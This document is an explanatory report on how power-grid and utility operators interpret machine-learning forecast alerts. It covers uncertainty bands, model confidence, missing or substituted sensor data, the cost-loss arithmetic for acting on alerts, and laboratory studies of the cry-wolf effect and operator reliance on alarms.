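# How infrastructure operators read forecast alerts: showing model confidence, forecast uncertainty and missing data

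## Control rooms, forecast alerts and the three things a display must convey

Infrastructure operators run power grids, pipelines, water systems and similar networks from control rooms. They monitor the system on screens and can intervene by opening a breaker, starting a pump, ordering a power plant to raise its output or cutting the supply to a district. For most of the job's history, the screens showed measurements. They now also show forecasts, many of them from machine-learning models, and the alerts those forecasts trigger. An operator who gets such an alert needs to know how uncertain the forecast is, how far to trust the model in this particular case, and whether all the model's usual input data have arrived. A display can convey one of these while hiding another.

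### The work and the screens

Svensson's *Being in Control* (2025), a Swedish thesis on power control rooms, describes a grid operator's main task as making decisions under time pressure in a system that keeps changing and often responds late. If generation suddenly drops, the operator has to work out whether a machine has failed, the weather has turned or something else has happened. Doing this well requires what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Forecasts help with the last of these. The operators and other specialists whom Svensson interviewed and surveyed said the job had moved from monitoring towards action as the grid became more volatile. They also expected automation to make it more passive again, which worries people who consider what would happen if the automation failed.

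A sensor on a line or pump sends its reading to a local controller. The controller passes it to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which feeds the operator's display. According to the trade site Energy Central, the consoles show real-time data, system status and alarms. Power dispatchers also use separate software to manage energy flows, the local distribution network and outages, according to *Power Distributors and Dispatchers*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET. Any step between the sensor and the display can fail, and the screen may look much the same afterwards.

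### Alarms and forecast alerts

An alarm signals that a measured condition is abnormal now and needs a timely response. For example, a transformer is too hot, or the pressure in a pipe has fallen below its limit. A forecast alert signals that a model predicts an abnormal condition later. The lead time varies a good deal. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E, 2025), the utility for much of northern and central California, reported that its meteorologists saw potential fire weather in their models on January 9, 2025, four days before an event dated January 13.

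An operator who doubts an alarm can check a second sensor or telephone a crew, but a forecast alert can't be checked this way because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Acting on the alert may also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Once the operator has switched off a power line, nobody can observe whether it would have started a fire that night. At best, a crew finds indirect evidence, such as a branch lying across the dead wires.

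The two kinds of signal overlap. Ice on wind turbines cuts their output for hours, and Cote (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Actionable Ways*, wants the forecast display to report during the event that ice is reducing generation, by roughly how much, and when a thaw is expected to end the loss. Cote directs forecasting at UL Solutions, which sells forecasts to grid operators. Part of that message describes the present and part is a prediction, and it helps operators to know which is which.

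### AI forecasts in use in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 an AI tool for forecasting solar power, Quartz Solar, went live in the control room of Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO). It combines machine learning, satellite images and weather data, and refines its forecasts minute by minute, whereas conventional weather models update every few hours. Its developer, Open Climate Fix, says in its announcement, *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools. NESO gives the same figure in a project report (2025), but only for forecasts up to two hours ahead, compared with the model it had in 2021.

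The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes these forecasts as averages over several models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. The forecasts cover two hours, a day and a week ahead. ERCOT's list of possible future uses still includes a tool that would warn operators when the weather makes large forecast errors likely.

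Models that predict equipment trouble are also becoming more common. PG&E is installing monitoring devices that draw on more than 5.5 million sensors, partly to detect early signs of failure, according to its *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026). The California regulator Energy Safety (2026) has approved a plan in which PG&E will also use machine learning to judge which assets to repair or replace before they break.

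PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026) describes the most elaborate of these systems, which the company uses to forecast fire risk. For each hour and each map cell of 0.7 square kilometers, one model estimates the probability of a power outage from the weather, the trees, the age of the poles and the location's record. A second model estimates the probability that an outage would cause an ignition. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the overall probability of an ignition. The system multiplies this by an index of how likely a fire is to grow large, and PG&E uses the result to help decide when to turn off the power. The underlying weather forecast runs 129 hours ahead, just over five days.

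PG&E scores its outage model by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen hour with an outage above a randomly chosen hour without one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scores 0.72 across outage causes and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a model could score perfectly and still state probabilities ten times too high, so an operator can't tell from the score whether a stated 5% is accurate.

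These examples all come from electricity, but the pattern extends beyond it. Guidance on AI in industrial control systems from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describes predictive models at every level, from field devices to the systems that supervise a whole site. The uses it describes include early warnings of equipment faults and recommendations to operators.

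### Uncertainty, confidence and availability

Forecast uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that a forecast allows, such as a range of wind speeds or a chance of crossing a limit. Weather services usually estimate it with an ensemble. They run the forecast many times, from slightly different starting points or with different models, and see how far the results diverge. The display may show this spread as a band. Cote puts two days' solar forecasts side by side, with bands 31.6 and 54.3 megawatts wide. A display may also show an exceedance probability, the chance that a quantity will cross a stated limit. If a band runs from the level with an 80% chance of being exceeded to the level with a 20% chance, the actual outcome should fall outside it on two days in five. An operator who has not been told to expect these misses will think the forecast is poor.

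Forecast probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, events given a 20% chance should happen 20% of the time. PG&E uses "calibration" to mean running its fire model over 30 years of past weather to set its shutoff guidance and see which historical fires occurred when that guidance would have called for a shutoff.

A band also covers only the sources of uncertainty that someone built into it. Wind turbines shut down in very strong wind to prevent damage, so a gale can cut a wind farm's output when a simple forecast predicts full power. In one of Cote's examples, neither the ensemble nor the 90% exceedance level, which marks the low end of expected output, showed this risk. Cote proposes shading the hours at risk and adding scenarios with and without the shutdown.

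Model confidence is a model's own score for how likely its output is to be right in a given case. A model that monitors a pump might output "bearing failure within a month" with a score of 0.9. Nine in ten such outputs won't necessarily be right, so the score needs calibration as much as a rain forecast does. For a yes-or-no prediction, the score and the forecast probability can be the same number, which is one reason people confuse them. They are different quantities when the forecast is itself a probability or a range. A 30% chance of a branch hitting a line looks the same on the screen whether it is based on thousands of similar evenings in the training data or none.

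The industry's vocabulary blurs the distinction between model confidence and forecast uncertainty. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft, uses the phrase "recognising when a forecast is confident or uncertain", and Cote refers to the width of a "confidence band". Both phrases describe the spread of possible outcomes.

Data availability is the plainest of the three: which of the inputs a forecast normally uses are present, current and in use.

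Each of these can be good while another is bad. Suppose a weather front will cross the North Sea tomorrow, but nobody can say whether it will arrive at noon or at six, so the forecast range for afternoon wind power is very wide. Every feed is up, the model's data include hundreds of such fronts, and its past ranges have contained the right share of outcomes. Nothing needs repair, and the operator's job is to plan for both an early and a late arrival. NESO's strategy proposes a similar display, with a handful of scenarios that include the earliest and latest times at which wind power might surge.

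A model's confidence score can stay high when conditions move outside its training range, even if every sensor is working. Suppose a model forecasts demand at one substation, and engineers reconfigure the network to move half a town onto it. The model learned from years when the town was connected elsewhere, so it still produces a narrow range with a high confidence score. NESO identifies abrupt changes like this, from switching and new connections, as a problem for its demand models.

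The third case is a wind gauge that has frozen at 12 kilometers per hour. The value is plausible, so a check for impossible readings lets it through. A short-range forecast that relies on the gauge treats the wind as calm and steady, and returns a narrow uncertainty band and a high confidence score. The forecast is worthless, even though both measures look fine. Plausible but wrong inputs like this can persist. ERCOT traces most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data, and says some of them could go unnoticed for over six months.

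An operator who sees only one wide range can't tell whether the forecast is uncertain, the model is doubtful or data is missing, and each problem calls for a different action. If the forecast is uncertain, the operator can wait for the next model run or prepare for several outcomes. Doubt about the model is a reason to ask a meteorologist or consult a second model, and a dead sensor is a reason to send somebody out to look. There is a reasonable argument for showing only the range, since a well-built model should widen it when a feed is down. But this depends on the developers having trained the model with gaps in its data and on the software registering the gap, and neither condition held for the frozen gauge.

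### Missing, stale, substituted and excluded data

Data, such as readings from a weather station, can be unavailable in several ways. If the station's radio link fails and its place on the map goes blank, the reading is missing. If the last reading is still on the screen an hour later as though it were fresh, it is a stale value. If software notices the gap and fills it with an average of the neighboring stations, or deliberately carries the last reading forward, the result is a substituted value. If the station is working but a meteorologist or a quality filter has removed it from the calculation, it is an excluded source.

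A blank is the least dangerous form of missing data because operators can see it. Stale and substituted values both look like ordinary data. The software has a record of each substitution and could display it, but it may have no record that a value is stale.

Excluding data is often good practice. When Southern California Edison (SCE) was building its network of weather stations for fire shutoffs, it did not use data from new stations until it had validated them. Meanwhile, it relied on an IBM forecasting tool and field observers with hand-held instruments. Critics in a regulatory proceeding objected that the company had live readings and was not using them. SCE replied that the critics misunderstood how such a network comes into service. Unlike the two sides in that dispute, an operator looking at a finished forecast may not know that such stations exist or that their data was excluded.

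NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) notes that small generators, such as those behind a customer's own meter, send NESO no readings. Operators therefore cannot see part of the system even when every feed is working. A count of working feeds can also mislead if the feeds share a source. NESO long bought its weather data from a single supplier, and its strategy calls this a "critical and single source of error".

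### A running example: the line on the ridge

In this hypothetical case, a power line crosses a dry, wooded ridge and supplies a small town. It is May, early for fire weather, and a windstorm is due tomorrow evening. The operator receives a forecast alert that the wind may blow branches onto the line and start a fire, and must decide whether to shut the line off before the storm arrives.

The forecast behind the alert draws on a regional weather model, several weather stations along the line, satellite estimates of how dry the vegetation is, and the line's outage history. The station on the ridge where gusts are usually strongest stopped reporting during the night.

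California utilities call this measure a Public Safety Power Shutoff, and PG&E describes it as a last resort. PG&E carried out its first May shutoff in 2026. A needless shutoff leaves many people without power for no benefit. SCE reports that it cut off more customers per event from 2023 to 2025 than in earlier years, and that the average length of an activation, in days, has risen every year since 2021. The lone operator is the main invented detail in this example. At PG&E, meteorologists and an emergency operations team share the work, and specialists apply their own judgment to every event.

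The operator on the ridge line needs to know the range of possible gusts, whether the model has much of a track record with May storms, and how the forecast handles the station that has stopped reporting. The forecast may leave the station out, fill in a value from the valley, or keep using last night's calm reading. PG&E's map display has many layers, including outage probability, fire potential, radar and weather-station data. The company's published list of layers includes none for model confidence or the state of the data feeds, but a list on a slide is weak evidence of what the full system can show.

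### Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

The operator's response also depends on experience with previous alerts. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to alarms after many have proved false. Alarm fatigue is reduced attention and response caused by a heavy load of alarms, whether false or unimportant. Either can occur without the other, although people use the terms interchangeably. A gas detector that goes off once a month and has been wrong every time will produce only the cry-wolf effect. During a major storm, an operator may receive hundreds of true alarms in an hour and stop taking them in, which is alarm fatigue alone. Better sensors would help in the first case but not in the second, which requires showing fewer alarms or ranking them.

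CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI systems add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes. Forecast alerts add to this problem because an alert can be justified even when nothing happens. If alerts go out at a 20% chance of trouble and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, four in five will be followed by no trouble, and they will feel like false alarms to the operators who got up at night for them.

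Evidence on how people respond to these alerts and displays comes from several sources. Decision theory can show when an alert of a given reliability deserves a response. Laboratory experiments vary one feature of a display at a time, and trials with working operators and forecasters test whether the results hold for them. Alarm logs, observation and interviews record what happens in real control rooms, and accident investigations reconstruct the failures. Regulators and standards bodies have written some of the lessons into rules. Where there are few studies of infrastructure, the evidence has to come from hospitals, weather services and aviation, although a nurse at a bedside monitor is not in the same position as a dispatcher with four days' warning.

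## When an alert deserves a response: the arithmetic

Even a good model's alerts about rare events are mostly false, but an operator may still be right to act on them. Signal detection theory explains why so many are false. Researchers first developed it for radar in the Second World War, according to CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), and it applies to any system that has to pick out a real event from noisy evidence. The cost-loss rule shows which alerts deserve action.

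### Hits, misses and false alarms

In each forecast period, an alert followed by damaging wind is a hit, an alert with no damaging wind after it is a false alarm, and damaging wind with no alert before it is a miss. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a system's performance by two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of periods with damaging wind in which the system issues an alert. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of periods without damaging wind in which it issues one.

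Imagine that the model for the ridge line reduces everything it knows about tomorrow evening to a single score. Scores tend to be higher before damaging winds than before ordinary ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the threshold is the score at which the system issues an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more events and produces more false alarms. Only better data or a better model can raise the sensitivity. If both groups of scores follow normal curves of the same width, the sensitivity is

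d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 2.9, so the centers of the two groups lie almost three standard deviations apart.

### Why most of the alerts are false

Suppose this detector runs for 1,000 forecast periods and a real event occurs in 2% of them. It catches 18 of the 20 events. It also issues false alerts in 5% of the other 980 periods, which makes 49. The operator therefore sees 67 alerts, of which 18, or 27%, are true. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If s is the base rate, meaning the share of periods with an event, then

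PPV = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F)

A vendor could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 5% for a system whose alerts are wrong 73% of the time, because the 5% is the share of quiet periods that trigger an alert. Operators experience only the share of alerts that are wrong, and Manzey and colleagues argue that they learn this figure from working with a system.

On a more sheltered line, where events occur in 0.2% of periods, the same detector produces 1.8 true alerts and 49.9 false ones per 1,000 periods, a PPV of 3.5%. For half the alerts to be true, with the hit rate still at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8% on the first line and 0.18% on the second. Collision warnings in road vehicles have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions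 that don't happen, because collisions are rare.

The absence of an alert is far more reliable than an alert. On the first line, 931 of the 933 periods without an alert have no event. Much of that reliability comes from the base rate, since 98% of all periods have no event.

### The cost-loss rule

Whether a 27% chance justifies a response depends on how the cost of responding compares with the loss it would prevent. Palmer and Richardson, of Oxford University and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), set out the standard rule in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014). A precaution costs C, whether or not the event happens. Without the precaution, the event causes a loss L. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking when pL exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L. In their example, the precaution costs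 a tenth of the loss, so the user should act on any probability above 10%.

L must be the loss that the precaution would prevent. On the ridge, most gusts above the limit start no fire, so L is the average loss over all such gusts, including the few disastrous ones. Suppose this average is 1,000 units and a shutoff costs the town and the utility 150, which makes the cost-loss ratio 0.15. The table uses this ratio for both lines.

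| Per 1,000 forecast periods | Events in 2% of periods | Events in 0.2% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 20 | 2 |
| True alerts | 18 | 1.8 |
| False alerts | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 27% | 3.5% |
| Cost of acting on every alert | 10,050 | 7,755 |
| Loss from ignoring every alert | 18,000 | 1,800 |

On the first line, the operator should act on the alerts even though nearly three in four are false. On the second, acting on them costs over four times as much as ignoring them. An operator who knows only that an alert has arrived should therefore respond to every alert on a given line or to none. Participants in laboratory experiments often respond to some alerts and ignore others.

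The 27% is also an average over strong and weak alerts. If the scores follow the normal curves described above, an alert that only just reaches the threshold has a 3.4% chance of being true, below the 15% that would justify a shutoff. Unless the display shows the probability, an operator can't tell this alert from one with a 60% chance of being true. For this utility, the best threshold is the score at which the probability reaches 15%. The detector would then catch only 77% of events, but its false alarm rate would fall to 1.4%, and the total cost of shutoffs and missed events would drop from 12,050 units to about 9,020.

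An appendix from the US National Academies applies the same logic to medical screening. The best threshold depends on how common the disease is, how much a false positive harms a patient and how much a true positive helps.

Forecasters use this arithmetic to score their models. On the scale that Palmer and Richardson describe, 0 means a forecast is no better than knowing how often the event usually happens, and 1 means it is perfect. ECMWF's *Predictability and economic value* gives the formula, which depends on the hit rate, the false alarm rate, the base rate and the user's cost-loss ratio. On the first line the detector scores 0.47 with its original threshold and 0.65 with the best one. Published scores often assume the best threshold for each user, so a control room with a fixed threshold may get much less value than they indicate. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological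 conditions* (2026) acknowledges this and calls its results potential value, as distinct from the value of a threshold chosen beforehand.

A yes-or-no forecast has one threshold built in, so it suits only some users. Palmer and Richardson compared a single forecast with an ensemble for summer rain over Europe, and the single forecast had no value for users with high or low cost-loss ratios. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) shows a similar pattern in AI weather models. For unusually strong wind one day ahead, a single forecast helped users with ratios between 0.08 and 0.28, while the ensemble helped those between 0.04 and 0.25 and had a higher peak value (0.34 against 0.23). From day seven, neither had any value for strong winds.

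A utility can have several cost-loss ratios, one for each possible response. A text message warning customers of a possible shutoff costs little, so a small probability justifies it. Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) records that the company notified 5,631 customers and cut off 65. Nearly 99% of the notifications were false if judged as predictions of a shutoff. They may still have been sensible as cheap precautions, although unneeded warnings also try customers' patience.

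### When a station drops out

Suppose the forecast for the ridge is a gust of 40 mph, and the operator should shut off the line if the chance of exceeding 45 mph is above 15%. When every station is reporting, the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 mph. The limit is 5 mph above the forecast, or 1.25 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is 10.6% and the operator should leave the line on.

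When the ridge station then fails, the central forecast stays at 40 mph, but the standard deviation rises to 6 mph. The limit is now 0.83 standard deviations above the forecast, the exceedance probability is 20.2%, and the operator should cut the power. The decision changes when the standard deviation passes 4.8 mph. A display that shows only the central forecast would look the same before and after the failure.

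These numbers are close to real ones. In the July event, Southern California Edison forecast gusts of 35 to 45 mph, with isolated gusts up to 50, and observed a peak of 46 mph, which is its usual starting limit for bare wires.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) derives how much a missing input adds to forecast error in a simple linear model. The variance of the error is the ordinary noise variance plus the variance in the missing input that the remaining inputs can't explain, weighted by how heavily the forecast relies on that input. On the ridge, the noise contributes 4² = 16 and the lost station contributes 20, for a total of 36, or 6². Losing a station whose neighbors duplicate it would add almost nothing. Zaffran and colleagues note that one missing input can add more uncertainty than many others together, so a count of missing feeds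 is a poor guide to how uncertain the forecast is.

Losing data can also weaken the case for taking the precaution. If the central forecast were 50 mph, the wider spread would lower the exceedance probability from 89% to 80%. An operator with a threshold of 15% would still act, but one with a threshold of 85% no longer would.

Suppose the software silently substitutes the station's last reading and keeps the old spread. If the substituted value leaves the central forecast at 40 mph, the screen shows 10.6% when the true figure is 20.2%. The operator leaves the line on and accepts an average loss of 202 units to avoid a shutoff costing 150. If the last reading came from a calm hour and pulls the forecast down to 38 mph, the screen shows 4%. In both cases the operator follows the rule correctly, but the displayed probability is wrong.

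### Calibrated on average, wrong tonight

The forecasting team could easily miss this error in its own statistics. Suppose the forecast states 10.6% on 1,000 evenings, and on 50 of them the ridge station is down and the software substitutes a value without changing the central forecast. Wind crosses the limit on about 100 of the 950 evenings with full data and on about 10 of the other 50, which is twice as many as the forecast implies for those 50. The total is about 110 against an expected 106, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 10. The forecast therefore passes a calibration check over all 1,000 evenings, even though its probability is about half what it should be when the station is down.

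Zaffran and colleagues studied the same problem in conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on past cases held back from its training. They proved that, if past and future cases are alike, a 90% interval still covers at least 90% of outcomes on average after software fills in missing inputs, whatever the reason they are missing. The guarantee does not hold for each pattern of missing inputs. In a simulation with three inputs, coverage fell far below 90% when the most informative input was missing, and fell further when others were missing too. Giving the model a record of which inputs were missing didn't solve the problem, and in a simulation with ten inputs, the standard method's intervals hardly widened as more of them disappeared. When the researchers deleted values from six real datasets, coverage for the worst pattern fell far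 below 90% on three of them. On the ridge, a 90% interval built for a standard deviation of 4 mph would cover only 73% of outcomes if the standard deviation rose to 6 mph.

Their remedy is to take past cases in which the station was working, hide its readings, and set the interval from the errors the model then makes. A utility with an archive of forecasts could do this for its most important stations. But the guarantee assumes that outages happen at random, and a wind gauge that tends to fail in gales breaks that assumption. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption by giving more weight to the past cases that best match the current one. The method has to estimate those weights, but poor estimates did only limited damage in the paper's experiments.

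Twenty feeds can fail in more than a million combinations, and no method can guarantee much about a combination that hardly ever appears in its data. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, proved that a method which guarantees coverage for every combination, without further assumptions, will usually return a uselessly wide interval for the rare ones. *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) proposes a method to make better use of scarce cases. It fits a forecast on data from all combinations, then learns a smaller correction from cases with the same combination as the current one.

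Most methods for putting a range on solar forecasts assume complete inputs, according to *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026), even though outages and communication failures often leave gaps in the measurements. Short gaps may do little harm. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) compared ordinary gap-filling with models that adapt to the available inputs, for wind power up to four hours ahead. The two did equally well when only the latest reading was missing, but the adaptive models were significantly better in longer gaps. This is a reason for a display to show how long a feed has been down, not just that it is down.

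### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule needs a cost and a loss, and few organizations have agreed on either. Herzog (2016), writing about health care, observes that decision makers are often unaware of the trade-off their threshold implies, and proposes working backward from the threshold to find it. For example, a utility that cuts power at a 5% chance of damaging wind is acting as though the loss were 20 times the cost. Choosing that ratio is a value judgment, as CREATE says of such trade-offs in aviation security.

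For each circuit, Southern California Edison divides a wildfire score by a shutoff score and counts a ratio above one as support for cutting the power. Safety makes up half of each score, and reliability and money a quarter each. The shutoff score assumes a 24-hour outage and a financial loss of $250 per customer. The wildfire score uses a simulated fire and the people, buildings and land in its path. If that score doesn't account for the chance of a fire, a ratio of one is the break-even point only when a fire is certain. At a 1% chance of fire, the ratio would have to be 100 to break even. The company's policy is defensible, but it doesn't follow the cost-loss rule. The company says that the probability of equipment failure doesn't directly affect its shutoff thresholds, because it considers a fire in high wind and dry vegetation an unacceptable risk.

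*Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data* (Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the missing probability, the chance of a fault at a particular time and place, as small and difficult to assess, and assumes that it is the same on every line. Fixed thresholds can also cut off more demand than necessary. On a synthetic model of California's grid, the study compared switching off every line above a risk threshold with choosing the lines together as a set. The second approach cut off about 80% less demand for the same wildfire risk because it accounted for how losing each line would affect supply.

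The rule is even less reliable for rare disasters. Lecture notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that the probability of a catastrophe may fall below the cost-loss ratio even though the event would ruin the user. Averages are a poor basis for a decision that cannot be repeated. The size of the loss is also disputed. The *Tail risk whitepaper draft*, published by the California utilities regulator, recounts an argument over whether models of the largest fires should cap their size. That choice can largely determine L, because a few enormous fires may account for most of the average loss.

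The detector's record is also too short to establish its hit rate precisely. If it has caught nine of the ten events so far, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. AI weather models also tend to help least where the loss is largest relative to the cost of acting. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the tested models provided little value for wind and rain at cost-loss ratios below 0.01.

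An operator also has evidence that the alert doesn't include. *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms* (Meyer and Ballas, 1997) treats the person and the warning system as two detectors, each with its own view of the situation. An operator can combine their evidence using odds. On the first line, an alert gives odds of 18 to 49 that the event is real. Suppose a crew on the ridge reports unexpectedly still air, and such reports are three times as common before quiet evenings as before damaging ones. The odds fall to 6 to 49, a probability of 11%, and the shutoff is no longer justified. This works only if the crew's report and the forecast are independent, so a second forecast that uses the same dead station adds much less than it seems to.

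Comparing only the options of acting and ignoring leaves out the value of checking an alert first. On the sheltered line, an alert has a 3.5% chance of being true, and ignoring it costs 35 units on average. If a check could establish with certainty whether the event was real, the operator would shut off the line only when it was, at an average cost of 5 units. The check is therefore worth up to 30 units, so it may well be worth making a phone call to check an alert that doesn't justify a shutoff.

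The rule treats each alert as if it were the only one, but each phone call takes the operator's attention away from everything else on the screens. If the forecast periods are hours, 67 alerts per 1,000 periods is 1.6 a day for one line, or about 80 a day for an operator responsible for 50 such lines. At five minutes each, checking them would take nearly seven hours.

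## Laboratory experiments on alarms that are sometimes false

An operator who can't check every alert must ignore some or act on some without checking. Psychologists usually study this choice by giving volunteers a demanding computer task, interrupting it with alarms, and controlling what share of the alarms are true. Most of these alarms concern a present condition, such as a faulty container or a nearby aircraft, so the results apply only partly to forecast alerts.

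### How people respond as the share of true alarms changes

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, a dissertation that also covers 138 students, found that alarm urgency and the difficulty of the main task modestly affected response rates.

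Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, breaks the cost-loss rule. Under that rule, someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones should respond to all of them or to none. If 30% of alarms are true and a person responds to 30% of them at random, then on average they correctly respond to 9% of all alarms (0.3 × 0.3) and correctly ignore 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so 58% of their decisions are correct. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 70% of the time.

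False alarms also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people responded promptly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but much more slowly when 25% were, the lowest share in the experiment. This delay matters more for an alarm about falling pipe pressure than for a forecast alert that arrives four days before the event.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did subtractions to order supplies while containers of product passed an automatic inspection point, about one every ten seconds. A red light meant the system had classified a container as bad, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. The experimenters varied the share of bad containers from 5% to 81% to create five groups in which 10%, 30%,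 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. In every group, the system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones.

An average response rate can hide a split between people who respond to nearly every alarm and people who ignore nearly all of them. The average rose from about 16% in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the two highest, which looks like matching, but individual response rates followed a different pattern. In the two highest groups, 16 of 21 students responded to at least 90% of alarms. In the other three groups, 16 of 35 students ignored at least 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all, including one in the group where nine alarms in ten were false.

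All-or-none behavior was much more common in this experiment than in the 1995 one. One possible reason is that these students first practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then learned the true figures. Being able to check alarms may also matter. In a 2003 review of his own experiments, cited by Manzey and colleagues, Bliss found that at most 12% of participants took an all-or-none approach when they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't.

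Students gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. With equal stakes, the break-even probability is 50%, so students who showed the cry-wolf effect by ignoring mostly false alarms were maximizing their scores. Ignoring the alarms also left them more time to order supplies. On the ridge line, the break-even probability was 15%, so ignoring an alert with a 30% chance of being true would be an expensive mistake. The experiment can't show how often people would make that mistake.

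### When people can check the alarm

In the second experiment, 80 students had the same job but could also open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether it was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students checked most alarms even when only 10% were true, and in the groups where 10% or 30% were true, only two of 32 students ignored more than half of the alarms. Decisions about alarms were 98% correct in the 10% group but only 82% correct in the 70% group, because students there often accepted an alarm without checking the image.

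The checks left students less time for the other task. In the three groups where at least half the alarms were false, students placed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the same groups in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, each check took longer, about 14 seconds, but the 60 students checked only slightly less often. Adding another task had a larger effect. The 60 students in the fourth experiment also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The group for whom 90% of alarms were false ignored most of them, and three of its 12 students ignored at least nine in ten. The group for whom 70% were true mostly complied without checking. A utility that wants operators to check doubtful alerts may therefore gain more by reducing their other work during a storm than by making each check a few seconds faster.

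Students were also more willing to risk a needless rework than a miss. Ignoring an alarm with a 10% chance of being true is wrong one time in ten, and so is accepting an alarm with a 90% chance. In the second and third experiments both mistakes lost students two points, yet they checked the 10% alarms far more often than the 90% alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant cover story may have made misses seem worse, or that people generally feel better about a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it.

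The heat image always showed whether an alarm was true, which no check can do for a forecast alert. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove before people behave as these students did.

### Compliance and reliance

The experiments also recorded how students responded to green lights. Compliance is acting when the system signals, and reliance is not acting when it does not. Meyer proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which people only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was. They kept responding to worthless warnings throughout, and found them particularly hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the continuous reading they were judging.

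If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, so operators would respond late or not at all. Misses should reduce only reliance, so operators would spend more time watching raw readings in case the system had missed something. Compliance should follow the positive predictive value, and reliance should follow the negative predictive value, which is the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong.

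The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits this account. In the three groups where a green light was right at least 86% of the time, every student relied on it, even though half the alarms were false in one of those groups and 90% in another. Where a green light was right only 41% of the time, two of ten students reworked nearly every container that got a green light. Students who could check were more sensitive to misses. In the second experiment, when the reliability of green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share of them that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. In the fourth experiment, which added an extra task, the same fall raised that share to only about 9%.

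Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). The automatic system monitor was 60% reliable and tended towards either false alarms or misses. The results were also consistent with the two-part account.

Other experiments found that compliance and reliance were not independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. Rice (2009) found that each kind of error affected both responses, but most harmed the one the theory predicted. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested independence directly in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which Manzey and colleagues list among the studies that challenge it.

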